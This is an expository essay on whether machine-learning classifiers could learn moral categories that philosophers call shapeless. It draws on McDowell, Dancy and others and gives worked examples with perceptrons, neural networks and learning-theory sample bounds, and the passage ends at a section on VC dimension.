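# Whether classifiers can learn moral categories that have no descriptive shape

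## What it means for a moral category to have no descriptive shape

People call some acts cruel and others generous, and they apply these words to acts they have never met before. Philosophers in metaethics, which studies what moral words mean and what, if anything, they refer to, have long disputed whether the acts a moral word picks out have anything in common that can be stated without moral words. The shapelessness thesis is the claim that no real similarity, statable in purely descriptive terms, unites all and only the cruel acts, or all and only the wrong ones. If that is right, it seems to follow that nobody could learn to apply "cruel" just by studying descriptions of acts alongside other people's verdicts on them. Statistical learning programs are trained on this kind of material, so researchers can use them to test that consequence.

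The philosopher Margaret Little illustrated the thesis with cruelty, in a passage from 2000 that Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014). Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel. A doctor who puts a needle into a patient's lower back to perform a spinal tap also causes pain, but that isn't cruel.

Suppose a learner has to find what the cruel acts share. It can't be pain, because the spinal tap is painful without being cruel, and the forgotten guest may never hear of the party. It can't be an intention to hurt, because the host just forgot. Only the cruel act involving the dog includes physical contact. The learner can add conditions about consent, medical need and what the host owed the guest, but eventually the conditions start to look like moral terms, as "owed" certainly does. Little concluded that nobody can say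 what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call "cruel" a thick term because it both describes and evaluates. "Generous" and "tactful" are also thick. "Wrong" and "good" are thin terms, which evaluate while describing very little. The entry *Thick Ethical Concepts* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with "selfish". A bad act is selfish only if the agent gives herself some priority over others. The shapelessness thesis applies to thick terms as well as thin ones, because a thick term's descriptive content supplies only part of what the term requires. Somebody who eats her own lunch gives herself priority over others, but nobody calls her selfish for it.

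### McDowell on supervenience

The idea goes back to John McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". Simon Blackburn, who disagreed with McDowell, called the idea "shapelessness" in the same year. McDowell was arguing against the view, which he found in R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, that moral judgment has two parts. On this view, someone who calls an act cruel detects some value-free feature of the act and also has an attitude to it, such as disapproval. McDowell doubted that every moral word has a corresponding feature that exists regardless of what anyone values, as this view requires.

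An obvious reply appeals to supervenience. Moral properties supervene on descriptive ones if there can be no moral difference without a descriptive difference. So if one act is cruel and another isn't, the acts or their settings must also differ descriptively. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts some version of supervenience, and it can seem to guarantee the value-free feature that the two-part picture needs.

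McDowell answered that supervenience requires cases with different verdicts to differ in value-free terms, but doesn't require cases with the same verdict to have anything value-free in common. However many cruel acts we describe in value-free terms, there may be no value-free way "of grouping just such items together". If there isn't, nobody could master a value-free word for these acts well enough to apply it to new ones. We might have to understand the word "cruel" first to see why the acts belong together.

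In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) clarifies that McDowell's point is about how people could learn a word, not about a gap in English. Someone could coin a value-free word for the cruel acts, but McDowell suspects that people could learn it only by relying on their grasp of "cruel". Roberts explains the "shape" of a concept as the real resemblance among the things that fall under it, and on her account a shapeless concept still has an evaluative shape. Cruel acts resemble one another in being cruel, but they share no resemblance that someone could recognize without that concept.

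### Two readings of the thesis

Väyrynen distinguishes two readings of the thesis, one about the meanings of moral terms and one about the things they apply to. On the weak reading, no descriptive similarity is part of a moral term's meaning, so somebody could understand "wrong" without knowing any descriptive formula for wrongness. On the strong reading, no descriptive similarity unites the term's extension, which is all the actual and possible things to which it correctly applies, so further inquiry wouldn't uncover one.

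The word "water" illustrates the difference between the weak and strong readings. People understood the word long before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, so "H2O" wasn't part of their understanding. Yet everything they correctly called water had that composition. A moral term could work the same way. Suppose a utilitarian thinks that an act is wrong whenever some alternative would have produced more happiness. She needn't think that "wrong" means this, so she can accept the weak reading. But she has to reject the strong one, because on her theory all wrong acts share a property that she can describe without moral words (assuming that "happiness" is not a moral word).

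The discussion below concerns the strong reading, because only that reading has consequences for a learner. A program can find patterns in cases without using dictionary meanings. If all cruel acts shared a hidden descriptive property, the program might find it, even if no speaker had ever thought of it.

Väyrynen, writing in 2014, found no direct argument for the strong reading anywhere in the literature. McDowell had claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen saw anyone explicitly defend was that the thesis may be true for all we know, and he remarks that it may equally be false. He mainly argues that if moral terms are shapeless, a great many non-moral terms are too. Roberts, who is far more sympathetic to the strong reading, agrees that nothing proves it, but adds that nothing disproves it either.

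Kirchin (2017) concludes from this, in *Thick Evaluation*, that reflection on the nature of moral concepts can't settle on its own whether the evaluative is shapeless. We also have to look at how people use the concepts, and he expects no definitive result even after a good deal of that work. He thinks the most that defenders can hope for is to be justified, after some empirical work, in supposing that the evaluative could be shapeless. So one of the thesis's more careful supporters already treats it as partly an empirical matter, though the evidence he has in mind is mostly ordinary experience with words like "kind", which is a small sample.

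### Outrunning and the outsider

Defenders of the thesis usually offer an observation rather than a direct argument. Kirchin calls it "outrunning" and introduced it in 2010 with the following example. Refusing to share chocolate with a young child who badly wants it might be cruel. If the adult refuses because the chocolate could harm the child's teeth, the refusal can be kind. But if somebody has just hurt the child's feelings and she needs comfort, it might be kinder to share the chocolate despite the risk to her teeth. Kirchin sees no point at which these additions must stop, so even a very long description of kind acts may not fully capture the concept.

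Väyrynen restates the observation as the claim that people who don't understand "kind" can't reliably predict whether a new act is kind just from the descriptive features of other kind acts. The shapelessness thesis is supposed to explain why they can't.

In the 2017 book, Kirchin considers the possibility that there are finitely many ways of being kind, whether five or 20,005. If so, diligent people could in principle list them all, so the interesting form of outrunning requires infinitely many. This seems right, but having infinitely many isn't enough. There are infinitely many possible heights above two metres, and "above two metres" captures all of them. The chocolate story therefore also has to show that the endless variations follow no describable pattern. A story with three stages can make that seem likely, but it can't establish it by itself.

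Some of the variation may also arise because the standard for applying many words shifts with the setting, as Väyrynen points out. An old bumblebee and an old redwood can differ greatly in age, and a person who collected examples of "old" without noting what each one was would find them baffling. What counts as generous likewise differs between millionaires and paupers. Väyrynen thinks that some moral terms do have a descriptive shape once the setting fixes a standard. He suggests that "selfish" might then apply to anyone who prefers her own happiness to a gain for others that is larger by a certain amount. He doesn't claim that shifting standards explain every case of outrunning, but examples from many settings will look more disorderly when mixed together than when sorted by setting.

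McDowell also devised the thought experiment that makes outrunning persuasive, which Blomberg (2007) reproduces at length in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*. A close-knit community has its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider watches how its members use the word for it. If a value-free feature guided their use, the outsider could in principle identify that feature and predict which new acts the members would count as virtuous, without sharing their admiration for such acts or even trying to make sense of it. McDowell asked whether it is plausible that an outsider could always do this, and he plainly expected the answer to be no.

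Roberts presents the argument as an inference to an explanation. If a descriptive classification matched the moral one, an outsider could learn to mimic the insiders without engaging with their evaluations. It isn't plausible that she could, and a ready explanation is that no matching descriptive classification exists.

Roberts describes another explanation while discussing a view she takes from Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. Perhaps some set of descriptive properties is present whenever an act is tactful, but is very hard to spot except by way of the evaluation. An outsider could then succeed, but would be very unlikely to. Both explanations predict that a human outsider will do badly, but they differ over a learner that can examine far more cases than any human observer. Such a learner could in principle find a pattern that is merely hard to spot, but it would fail if there were no pattern,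 however many cases it examined.

Hare denied that the outsider would fail. In a 1997 reply, which Blomberg quotes, he imagined a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities people call kind without esteeming them. This person then meets someone whose qualities are slightly different from the familiar ones but very like them. Hare saw no difficulty in the hard-bitten person predicting that others will call the newcomer kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a descriptive sense, when the thought experiment was meant to ask whether it has one. The objection is fair, because Hare's example depends on the newcomer's qualities being "very like" the familiar ones, and the dispute is about whether kind people are very like one another in any respect that a hard-bitten observer could pick out. However, McDowell's side has only its sense of what is plausible to rely on. Blomberg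 calls that intuition contestable, and it isn't obviously better evidence than Hare's.

### A classifier in the outsider's place

A classifier is a procedure, usually fitted to examples, that takes facts about a case, called features and commonly given as numbers, and returns a category. To fit the classifier, an algorithm adjusts it until its outputs match the labels on a set of training cases as closely as they can. Here each label is an insider's verdict, such as "cruel" or "not cruel". Researchers then count how often the classifier agrees with the insiders on test cases, which were not used in the fitting.

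*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. Then she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. We can turn this story into training cases by describing each stage with two numbers, the lives saved by breaking the promise and the lives lost. If five deaths stand in for "many more", the cases are (0, 0) labelled "wrong", (1, 0) labelled "right", and (1, 5) labelled "wrong".

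When these three points are plotted on a graph, a straight line can separate the right act from the two wrong ones. The line is a decision boundary, the surface in the space of features that separates the cases a classifier accepts from those it rejects. One such line classifies an act as right when lives saved minus lives lost is more than 0.5. Another does so when lives saved minus a tenth of lives lost is more than 0.6. Both fit all three training cases, but they disagree about a test case in which the breach saves two people and four die. The first line classifies the act as wrong, since 2 − 4 = −2, and the second classifies it as right, since 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The training labels aren't enough to choose between the two lines, but we can use the insider's verdict on the new case to do so.

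Neither line involves any concern for promises or lives, or any grasp of the word "wrong", so a classifier can stand in for McDowell's outsider. In one respect it is a better outsider than a visiting anthropologist, who would almost inevitably understand much of what the people around her care about. It can also work through more cases than she could, so it can help show whether a descriptive pattern is missing or merely hard to find. If a classifier given only descriptions and insiders' verdicts agreed with insiders about new cases of every sort, as reliably as they agree with one another, then an outsider could mimic them, and the argument that Roberts sets out would have a false premise. Failure would be harder to interpret, because it could also result from too few training cases, a badly chosen method, or features that leave out something relevant.

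Choosing the features also raises a philosophical problem. They must be free of moral words, or the classifier is no longer an outsider, and philosophers disagree about which words qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on thick concepts follows Frank Jackson in treating descriptive words as roughly those that people would put on the "is" side of the line between "is" and "ought", and it allows that a word like "honest" may not fall definitely on either side. Roberts thinks that someone who denies that thick concepts can be broken down into description plus thin evaluation will count even "suffering" as evaluative. Such a philosopher wouldn't consider a classifier an outsider if it received the amount of suffering as a feature, though most other people would think the feature was fair to include.

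The features must also describe enough of the act's surroundings. Roberts argues that if shapelessness is true, two acts could share all their own descriptive features and still differ in tact because of something in their surroundings. She thinks only a description of the entire world would rule this out. No data set comes close to describing that much. If a simple classifier receives identical features for two such acts, it must return the same answer for both, so it will get one of them wrong however well it is trained.

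Lastly, the shapelessness thesis concerns which acts are correctly called "cruel", whereas the outsider tries to predict which acts insiders call "cruel", and insiders make mistakes. Väyrynen charitably assumes that the argument is about cases where the insiders are right. Real verdicts come with no such guarantee, so a program trained on them might learn the community's errors too.

### Four claims under one word

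Writers use "shapeless" for claims of quite different strength, and a given experimental result may count against one of them while leaving another alone.

The mildest version of the claim is that no single descriptive property belongs to all the cruel acts and to no others. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, states the thesis in roughly these terms, as the absence of any natural commonality, and looks for support in Wittgenstein's remarks about games. One game may share a property with a second, and the second may share a different property with a third, without any property being common to them all. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance. A category like this can still follow a very simple rule. If three properties link all the games in the chain, then every game has at least one of the three, and a learner could easily use that as the rule.

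A stronger claim is that no short rule, even one that lists several alternatives, would let people sort cruel acts from the rest. The poor record of attempts to define "cruel" or "kind" supports this fairly well. But the lack of a short rule doesn't show that a category is shapeless, because its members may still share a descriptive similarity. No short formula in latitude and longitude separates land from sea, yet all the places on land have something quite plain in common. Väyrynen argues that shapelessness wouldn't follow even if the descriptive patterns behind moral words were too complex for language or thought to capture. Tsu does infer shapelessness from the failure of rules, arguing that any property common to all right acts would yield a principle about right acts. That is true if the principle can be as long and complicated as one likes, but not if it must be one that a person could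 state and use.

The thesis is that no descriptive similarity, long or short, unites everything in the category. Its meaning depends on what counts as a similarity. Supervenience guarantees a kind of descriptive condition, since one could in theory join the complete descriptions of every possible cruel act with "or". According to *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both defenders and opponents of moral principles generally agree that such lists are not principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. Roberts likewise denies that tact consists in a long "or" list of this kind. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, by contrast, accept alternatives joined by "or" as a genuine commonality, and argue that people's competence with moral words proves there must be one. It's hard to say where, between three alternatives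 and an endless list, the alternatives stop counting as a similarity, and much of the disagreement comes from people placing that point differently.

The strongest claim is that no pattern connects descriptions to verdicts, as if someone had tossed a coin once for each complete description and recorded the result. Supervenience would still hold, since the same description would always get the same verdict, but learning verdicts from descriptions would be impossible. Defenders of shapelessness don't need to go this far. Roberts allows that tactful acts may all be of some rough descriptive sort, having to do with concern for other people's feelings, although the sort doesn't settle which acts are tactful. Väyrynen notes that a shapeless term can still figure in several loose generalisations, each true other things being equal, with no similarity uniting the acts they cover. A classifier could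 learn regularities like these and identify cruel or tactful acts a good deal better than by guessing, even if the shapelessness thesis is true.

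## How a classifier learns a category whose members share no feature

Tsu's version of Wittgenstein's chain of games has four members. G1 and G2 share a property F1, G2 and G3 share F2, and G3 and G4 share F3. If 1 stands for having a property and 0 for lacking it, G1 is (1, 0, 0), G2 is (1, 1, 0), G3 is (0, 1, 1) and G4 is (0, 0, 1). The sum F1 + F2 + F3 is 1, 2, 2 and 1 for these games, and 0 for something with none of the properties. A classifier that accepts a case whenever the sum is greater than 0.5 will accept all four games and reject anything that has none of the three properties.

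This classifier is a linear unit. It multiplies each feature by its own weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Here the weights are all 1 and the threshold is 0.5. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron, a linear unit with a procedure for finding the weights from examples. The procedure takes the training cases one at a time and changes nothing when the unit's answer is right. If the unit misses a member of the category, the procedure adds that case's features to the weights and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit accepts a non-member, the procedure subtracts the features and raises the threshold by 1.

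Suppose the weights and the threshold start at 0, and the training cases are the four games followed by a non-game with none of the three properties. The unit misses G1, because 0 isn't greater than 0, so the weights become (1, 0, 0) and the threshold becomes −1. It gets the other games right but accepts the non-game, which moves the threshold back to 0. On the second pass it misses G3, which changes the weights to (1, 1, 1) and the threshold to −1. It then accepts the non-game again, and the threshold returns to 0. On the third pass it gets every case right, so it has found the sum F1 + F2 + F3 after four corrections. Rosenblatt's procedure always eventually finds weights and a threshold that fit the training cases, if any exist.

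Tsu considers the complaint that "F1 or F2 or F3" is too trivial to count as something the games have in common, since the four games also trivially share the property of being G1, G2, G3 or G4. He accepts that an "or" list of properties is less trivial than an "or" list of games, but sees no proof that real concepts have such a list of properties. The difference matters in practice to a learner, because the list of four games can't help it classify a fifth. If the fifth game has F1 and F3, its properties add up to 2, so the linear unit accepts it.

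Many everyday categories seem to have roughly this structure. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked 400 students to write down the attributes of 120 everyday things, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and weapons. Each thing was described by 20 students. They found just one attribute shared by all 20 items in four of the categories, and none in the other two. Even a shared attribute could be of little use for sorting, because items outside the category can have it too. People eat every kind of fruit, for example, but they also eat many other things.

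Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, and scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. Items with high scores tended to be ones other people had rated as good examples of the category. For furniture, they rated chairs highest and telephones lowest. The score is a weighted sum of features, which is also what a linear unit computes.

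### When a feature changes direction

A linear unit gives each feature a single weight, so a feature that counts against one act counts against every act. But the philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks a feature that counts against an act in one setting may count in favour of it in another. Such a change is a context reversal, and philosophers call the general view holism about reasons. Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. Levine summarises some of his examples in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*. It is usually good to return what you borrowed, but not if you learn that the lender had stolen it. Telling the truth is generally good, but it would be regrettable to willingly tell a Gestapo agent the truth, even about the time of day.

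We can turn the truth-telling example into a small learning problem. Let F be 1 if a statement is false and 0 if it is true. Let H be 1 if the hearer is trying to find and kill someone and 0 otherwise. Suppose that making a statement is morally wrong when exactly one of F and H is 1.

| Act | F | H | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an ordinary hearer the truth | 0 | 0 | not wrong |
| Lying to an ordinary hearer | 1 | 0 | wrong |
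| Telling a hunter the truth | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| Lying to a hunter | 1 | 1 | not wrong |

No linear unit can reproduce this table. Suppose that one could, by classifying an act as wrong whenever aF + bH is greater than a threshold t. The four verdicts would then require the following:

- Telling an ordinary hearer the truth isn't wrong, so 0 ≤ t.
- Lying to an ordinary hearer is wrong, so a > t.
- Telling a hunter the truth is wrong, so b > t.
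- Lying to a hunter isn't wrong, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the two conditions for wrong acts gives a + b > 2t, and adding the two for acts that aren't wrong gives a + b ≤ 2t. No numbers satisfy both, so Rosenblatt's procedure would never stop correcting the weights. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", or XOR, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

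The problem disappears if the unit receives one more feature, the product FH, which is 1 only when someone lies to a hunter. The unit can then classify an act as wrong when F + H − 2FH is greater than 0.5. This expression equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 going down the table, as required. We can also write it as (1 − 2H)F + H, where F is multiplied by 1 when the hearer is ordinary and by −1 when the hearer is a hunter. Falsity therefore counts against the statement in the first case and in favour of it in the second. A single fixed formula with no moral words in it produces both effects, so context reversal isn't enough to make a category shapeless.

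The same formula helps answer an objection that Tsu draws from John Horty's work on default reasoning. Someone told that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety flies, and will withdraw the inference if told that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu thinks that understanding a concept involves knowing defaults like this one, and that they have no place in a theory on which everything under the concept has something in common. But suppose one hearer in a thousand is a hunter, whether or not the speaker lies. Someone who knows the formula, and knows only that a statement was false, can conclude with 99.9% confidence that making it was wrong. She will withdraw the conclusion if she learns that the hearer was a hunter. Her default follows from applying a rule without exceptions to incomplete information.

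### Hidden layers and larger spaces

In this example we supplied the product FH by hand because we knew it would help. That isn't practical with many features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, any of which might matter.

A neural network can construct the combinations itself if it has a hidden layer, a set of units between the features and the output. Two hidden units are enough for the truth-telling example. The first, EITHER, outputs 1 when F + H is greater than 0.5. The second, BOTH, outputs 1 when F + H is greater than 1.5, so its output always equals the product FH. A final unit classifies the act as wrong when EITHER minus BOTH is greater than 0.5.

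The hidden layer gives each act a new description. In terms of F and H, lying to an ordinary hearer is (1, 0) and telling a hunter the truth is (0, 1), so the two wrong acts differ in every feature. In terms of EITHER and BOTH, each is (1, 0). *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) explains that a network without hidden units can only use the coding that the outside world provides, and so maps similar inputs to similar outputs. In the truth-telling example, each act is most similar in that coding to two acts with the opposite verdict.

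The same three researchers popularised a way of training hidden layers in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Their method repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, a measure of how far the network's output is from the desired output. The units have to respond gradually, because with an abrupt threshold a small change in a weight usually makes no difference to the error. Working backwards from the output, the algorithm calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. According to cybertronai's *XOR*, a web page about the original experiment, a network with two hidden units took about 558 passes through the four cases to train. About two runs out of hundreds got stuck at weights that still gave wrong answers but that no small change could improve.

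Support vector machines, developed in the 1990s, obtain the products in another way. They map each case into a space with extra coordinates, including products of the original features, and find a flat boundary there. With coordinates F, H and FH, the four acts in the table become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and a flat surface can separate the two wrong acts from the others. Many surfaces would do this, and the method selects the one farthest from the nearest cases on either side.

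The larger space may have a huge number of coordinates, but the algorithm uses only the inner product of each pair of cases, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. A function called a kernel calculates this number from the original features, so the coordinates in the larger space don't have to be computed. One common kernel takes the inner product of the original features, adds 1 and squares the total. For telling a hunter the truth, (0, 1), and lying to a hunter, (1, 1), the original inner product is 1, so the kernel gives 4. Multiplying out the square shows that 4 is also the inner product in a space with six coordinates: 1, √2F, √2H, √2FH, F² and H². With a hundred features, the corresponding space has 5,151 coordinates, but the kernel takes only about a hundred multiplications.

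These methods bear on an argument that Tsu takes from Jay Garfield. It says that if wrong acts shared a feature people could learn, its description would have to be short and clear, because human minds are limited. Yet nobody has managed to state it. Those who reply that the feature is too complicated to state must explain how people could learn it. Back-propagation is one example of how this could happen, since it adjusts numbers without formulating a rule, and the resulting weights needn't correspond to anything a person could say. This doesn't show that people learn moral words in the same way.

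### Representing a boundary and finding it

Hidden layers can do far more than form products. Suppose we want a network to classify positions on a map of a horseshoe-shaped island as on land or not. A linear unit divides the map with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side. Four such units, plus a unit that outputs 1 only when all four do, can pick out a rectangle. The rectangle is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A horseshoe isn't convex, but we can cover it with many small rectangles and add a final unit that outputs 1 when at least one of them contains the position. With more and smaller rectangles, the network's boundary can match the coast as closely as we like.

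The same construction works with more than two features, with flat surfaces in place of the lines and many-sided solids as the pieces. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can match any reasonably well-behaved region, except on a part of the space that we can make as small as we like. Results like this are called universal approximation theorems.

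The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for any moral category, however irregular, but not that a large network could learn them. Suppose we describe acts by 20 yes-or-no features, which allows 1,048,576 different descriptions. A network could have a separate hidden unit for each description that gets the verdict "wrong". This network would copy the long "or" list that supervenience guarantees, and we could build it just as easily if someone had chosen all the verdicts by tossing a coin. So we can't infer whether a category has a descriptive shape from the fact that a network can represent it.

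Fitting the training cases isn't good evidence of a pattern. If verdicts are assigned to descriptions by coin toss, a large enough network can memorise the verdicts for half of the descriptions, but it will be right only about half the time on the rest.

Learning can fail even when the pattern is very simple. Suppose a learner is trained on the first three acts in the truth-telling table but not the lie to the hunter. The rules F + H > 0.5 and F + H − 2FH > 0.5 both fit all three acts, but only the first, simpler rule classifies the lie to the hunter as wrong. Which rule the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some rules to others that fit its examples equally well. A learner with an unsuitable bias may need a great many examples.

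### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

A learner can also classify new acts by comparing them with acts in its training data. A prototype classifier averages the training cases in each category and assigns a new case to the category with the nearest average. A nearest-neighbour classifier instead stores all the training cases and gives a new case the label of the stored case most like it.

A classifier with one prototype per category can't solve the truth-telling example, because the average of the wrong acts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), is (0.5, 0.5), and so is the average of the acts that aren't wrong. A second prototype for either category is enough. For example, a classifier with separate prototypes for lying to an ordinary hearer and for telling a hunter the truth gets all four acts right.

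A nearest-neighbour classifier that has stored all four acts will classify each correctly. If it has no stored example of lying to a hunter, the closest acts it has stored are lying to an ordinary hearer and telling a hunter the truth, which each differ from the missing act in one feature. Both are morally wrong, so the classifier mislabels lying to a hunter as wrong too. One stored example of lying to a hunter would correct the error.

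Irrelevant features cause more trouble. Suppose each description also includes 50 facts irrelevant to the verdict, such as whether it was raining, and each is as likely to be true as false. Two lies told to hunters will differ in 25 of these facts on average, give or take three or four. A lie and a truth told to hunters will differ in 26 features on average, because they also differ in F. The stored act that most resembles a new one will therefore often have the opposite verdict. We can avoid this by giving F and H much more weight in the comparison, but a person or a training procedure first has to discover that these are the features that matter.

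People seem to find some members of a category clearer than others. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged in two separate sessions whether various things belonged to various categories. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't. They disagreed about things like bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

Tsu cites a similar finding by Rosch, whose subjects identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins as birds. He thinks this counts against the idea that people grasp something common to all birds, since robins and penguins would seem to share it equally. But a linear unit can give different scores to members that all satisfy the same condition. In the example with the four games, G2 and G3 score 2 while G1 and G4 score 1, so G1 and G4 are closer to the threshold. If people are slower and less consistent about cases near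 a threshold, we would expect the results that Rosch and the 1978 study found.

### Dancy's reply to the learning argument

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so they must have picked up some pattern in the examples. Dancy's *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) answered an early draft of their argument. Dancy argues that even if we learn moral concepts from instances, the instances needn't be similar in a way that only a believer in moral principles can accept. Drawing on Rosch's account of prototypes, he says a learner can become familiar with typical wrong acts and judge new acts by comparing them with these, without finding anything that all wrong acts share. He also suggested that neural networks might learn right from wrong without moral rules, an idea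 that Guarini later tested.

Rosch's research supports this reply only indirectly. Rosch and Mervis said that they weren't offering a model of how people learn categories, and Rosch later repeated that her principles concern how categories form in a culture, not how children learn them. Still, in Rosch and Mervis's experiments with invented categories of letter strings, people more easily learned the strings that had more in common with the rest of their category. This gives Dancy some evidence about learning, though categories of letter strings are very different from wrongness. There are also rival accounts of moral concepts. *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts*, for instance, defends the view that people sometimes classify acts using something like a theory.

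A more serious difficulty is that Rosch and Mervis set out to explain typicality by adding up attributes one by one, without any interactions between them. Dancy's holism, however, implies that moral features do interact, as F and H do in the truth-telling example, where adding them up fails. He can still say that people remember many particular acts instead of one average. He thinks of a prototype as a concrete instance, with plenty of features that don't matter, which makes his learner closer to a nearest-neighbour classifier. But that learner needs a way to tell which features matter.

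Whether the reply succeeds depends on which claim Dancy wants to defend. It succeeds if the claim is only that no single property belongs to all wrong acts, since learners can manage without such a property. It also succeeds if the claim is that no short rule separates wrong acts from the rest, because a learner can store hundreds of examples that nobody could condense into one. But if no pattern at all connected descriptions to verdicts, prototypes would be useless, because the most similar remembered act would have the right verdict only by luck.

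The shapelessness thesis itself is harder to assess, because the assessment depends on how the learner measures similarity. Tsu presses Jackson, Pettit and Smith on which standard of similarity they have in mind, since jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, are alike by some standards and very different by others. Dancy faces the same question. Suppose his learner compares acts by their descriptive features. Being closer to the remembered wrong acts than to the other remembered acts is then also a descriptive condition, although a long one. If it held of all and only the wrong acts, it would be a good candidate for the similarity that the thesis denies. If it held of only most wrong acts, the thesis could still be true, and the learner would make mistakes, as people do.

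Alternatively, the learner might compare acts by how similar they are in morally relevant respects. This is closer to McDowell's view, on which people who understand a moral word share a sense of which acts are alike. The thesis could then be true even if the learner never made a mistake. But a learner with that sense of similarity isn't an outsider, so its success wouldn't show that anyone could learn the category from descriptions and verdicts alone.

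## How many examples an irregular category needs

An outsider hears verdicts on only a few of the possible acts and has to judge the rest from those. The number of verdicts she needs depends on how irregular the category is. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can achieve with limited examples, gives ways to calculate that number.

The theory measures success by generalization error. Kanade's *Computational Learning Theory* defines this as the probability that the learner's rule and the correct rule disagree about a new case drawn at random from the same source as the training cases. A "rule" is any assignment of verdicts to descriptions, however long or irregular. A rule can match every training case and still have a generalization error of 50%, as happens when a network memorises the results of coin tosses.

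### Counting the rules

Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 descriptions. One simple kind of rule for classifying them is a conjunction, such as "the act breaks a promise, nobody's life is at risk, and the other person hasn't agreed to it". A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion.

Suppose the correct rule is one of these, and the learner picks any conjunction that fits all its training cases. The learner fails if the rule it picks gives the wrong verdict on more than 10% of new cases. Such a rule has less than a 0.9 chance of matching any one training case, so its chance of matching 250 of them is less than 0.9^250, or about 3.6 in a trillion. Even with 3.5 billion rules to choose from, the chance that any such rule matches all 250 cases is below 1.3%.

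UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1* gives the general formula. If H is the class of rules the learner considers and |H| is the number of rules in it, the following number of examples m is enough:

m ≥ (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/d))

Here e is the error we are willing to tolerate, d is the chance we are willing to take of ending up with a worse rule than that, and ln is the natural logarithm. With e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, a single conjunction needs 10 × (21.97 + 3.00), or about 250 examples. (The formula rounds in the cautious direction, which is why it allows for a 5% chance of failure where the direct calculation gave 1.3%.)

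The number of examples needed depends on the number of possible rules only through its logarithm, so a learner can consider vastly more rules with modestly more examples. Suppose a gerrymandered category is made of ten conjunctions joined by "or". The ten need not have anything in common. One might cover broken promises to relatives, and another jokes told at funerals. There are at most 3^200 such rules, for which the formula gives about 2,230 examples, or roughly 0.2% of the possible descriptions.

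| Category | Number of rules | ln of that number | Enough examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conjunction | 3^20 | 22.0 | 250 |
| Ten conjunctions joined by "or" | at most 3^200 | 219.7 | 2,228 |
| Any assignment of verdicts | 2^1,048,576 | 726,817 | about 7.3 million |

In the last row, the learner's hypotheses include every possible assignment of verdicts to descriptions, and the formula gives seven times as many examples as descriptions.

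The formula only gives a number of examples that is enough, so the last row doesn't prove that a learner needs nearly that many. We can calculate the number needed directly for a category with no pattern. Suppose coin tosses decided all the verdicts and every description were equally common. The learner would be right on every description it had seen and on half of the others, so to be right 90% of the time it must have seen 80% of all the descriptions. Because random examples often repeat, this takes about 1.7 million of them. After 2,230 examples the learner would be right 50.1% of the time, and its accuracy on unseen descriptions would stay at 50% however many examples it saw. So a learner can learn a very jagged category from a tiny fraction of the possible cases, but it can only memorise a patternless one.

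### What the guarantee assumes

The formula assumes that the correct rule is in the class. Insiders sometimes make mistakes, and then the class may contain no rule that matches all their verdicts. UW-Madison's version for this situation replaces 1/e with 1/(2e²). For ten conjunctions, it requires about 11,100 examples instead of 2,230, and it guarantees only that the learner's error on new cases will probably exceed its error on the training cases by no more than 10 percentage points.

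It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) give an example in which this assumption fails, in their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni's book on learning theory and induction. A learner could predict lung cancer quite accurately from nicotine-stained clothes. If the government then made everyone wash their clothes, the rule would stop working, because the policy would change the correlation between stains and cancer.

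The same problem is harder to notice in moral cases. In the truth-telling example, where one hearer in a thousand is a hunter, a learner might adopt the rule that a statement is wrong if and only if it's false. This rule errs on only 0.1% of new cases, far below the tolerated 10%, but it gets every case involving a hunter wrong. Philosophers who defend shapelessness mostly argue from unusual cases like these, and we can infer very little about such cases from a guarantee about average error.

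### Shattering and VC dimension

We can't work out how many examples a classifier needs by counting the possible rules if there are infinitely many of them. The weights of a linear unit can be any numbers, so the formula would give an infinite number of examples, yet linear units do learn from finite samples.

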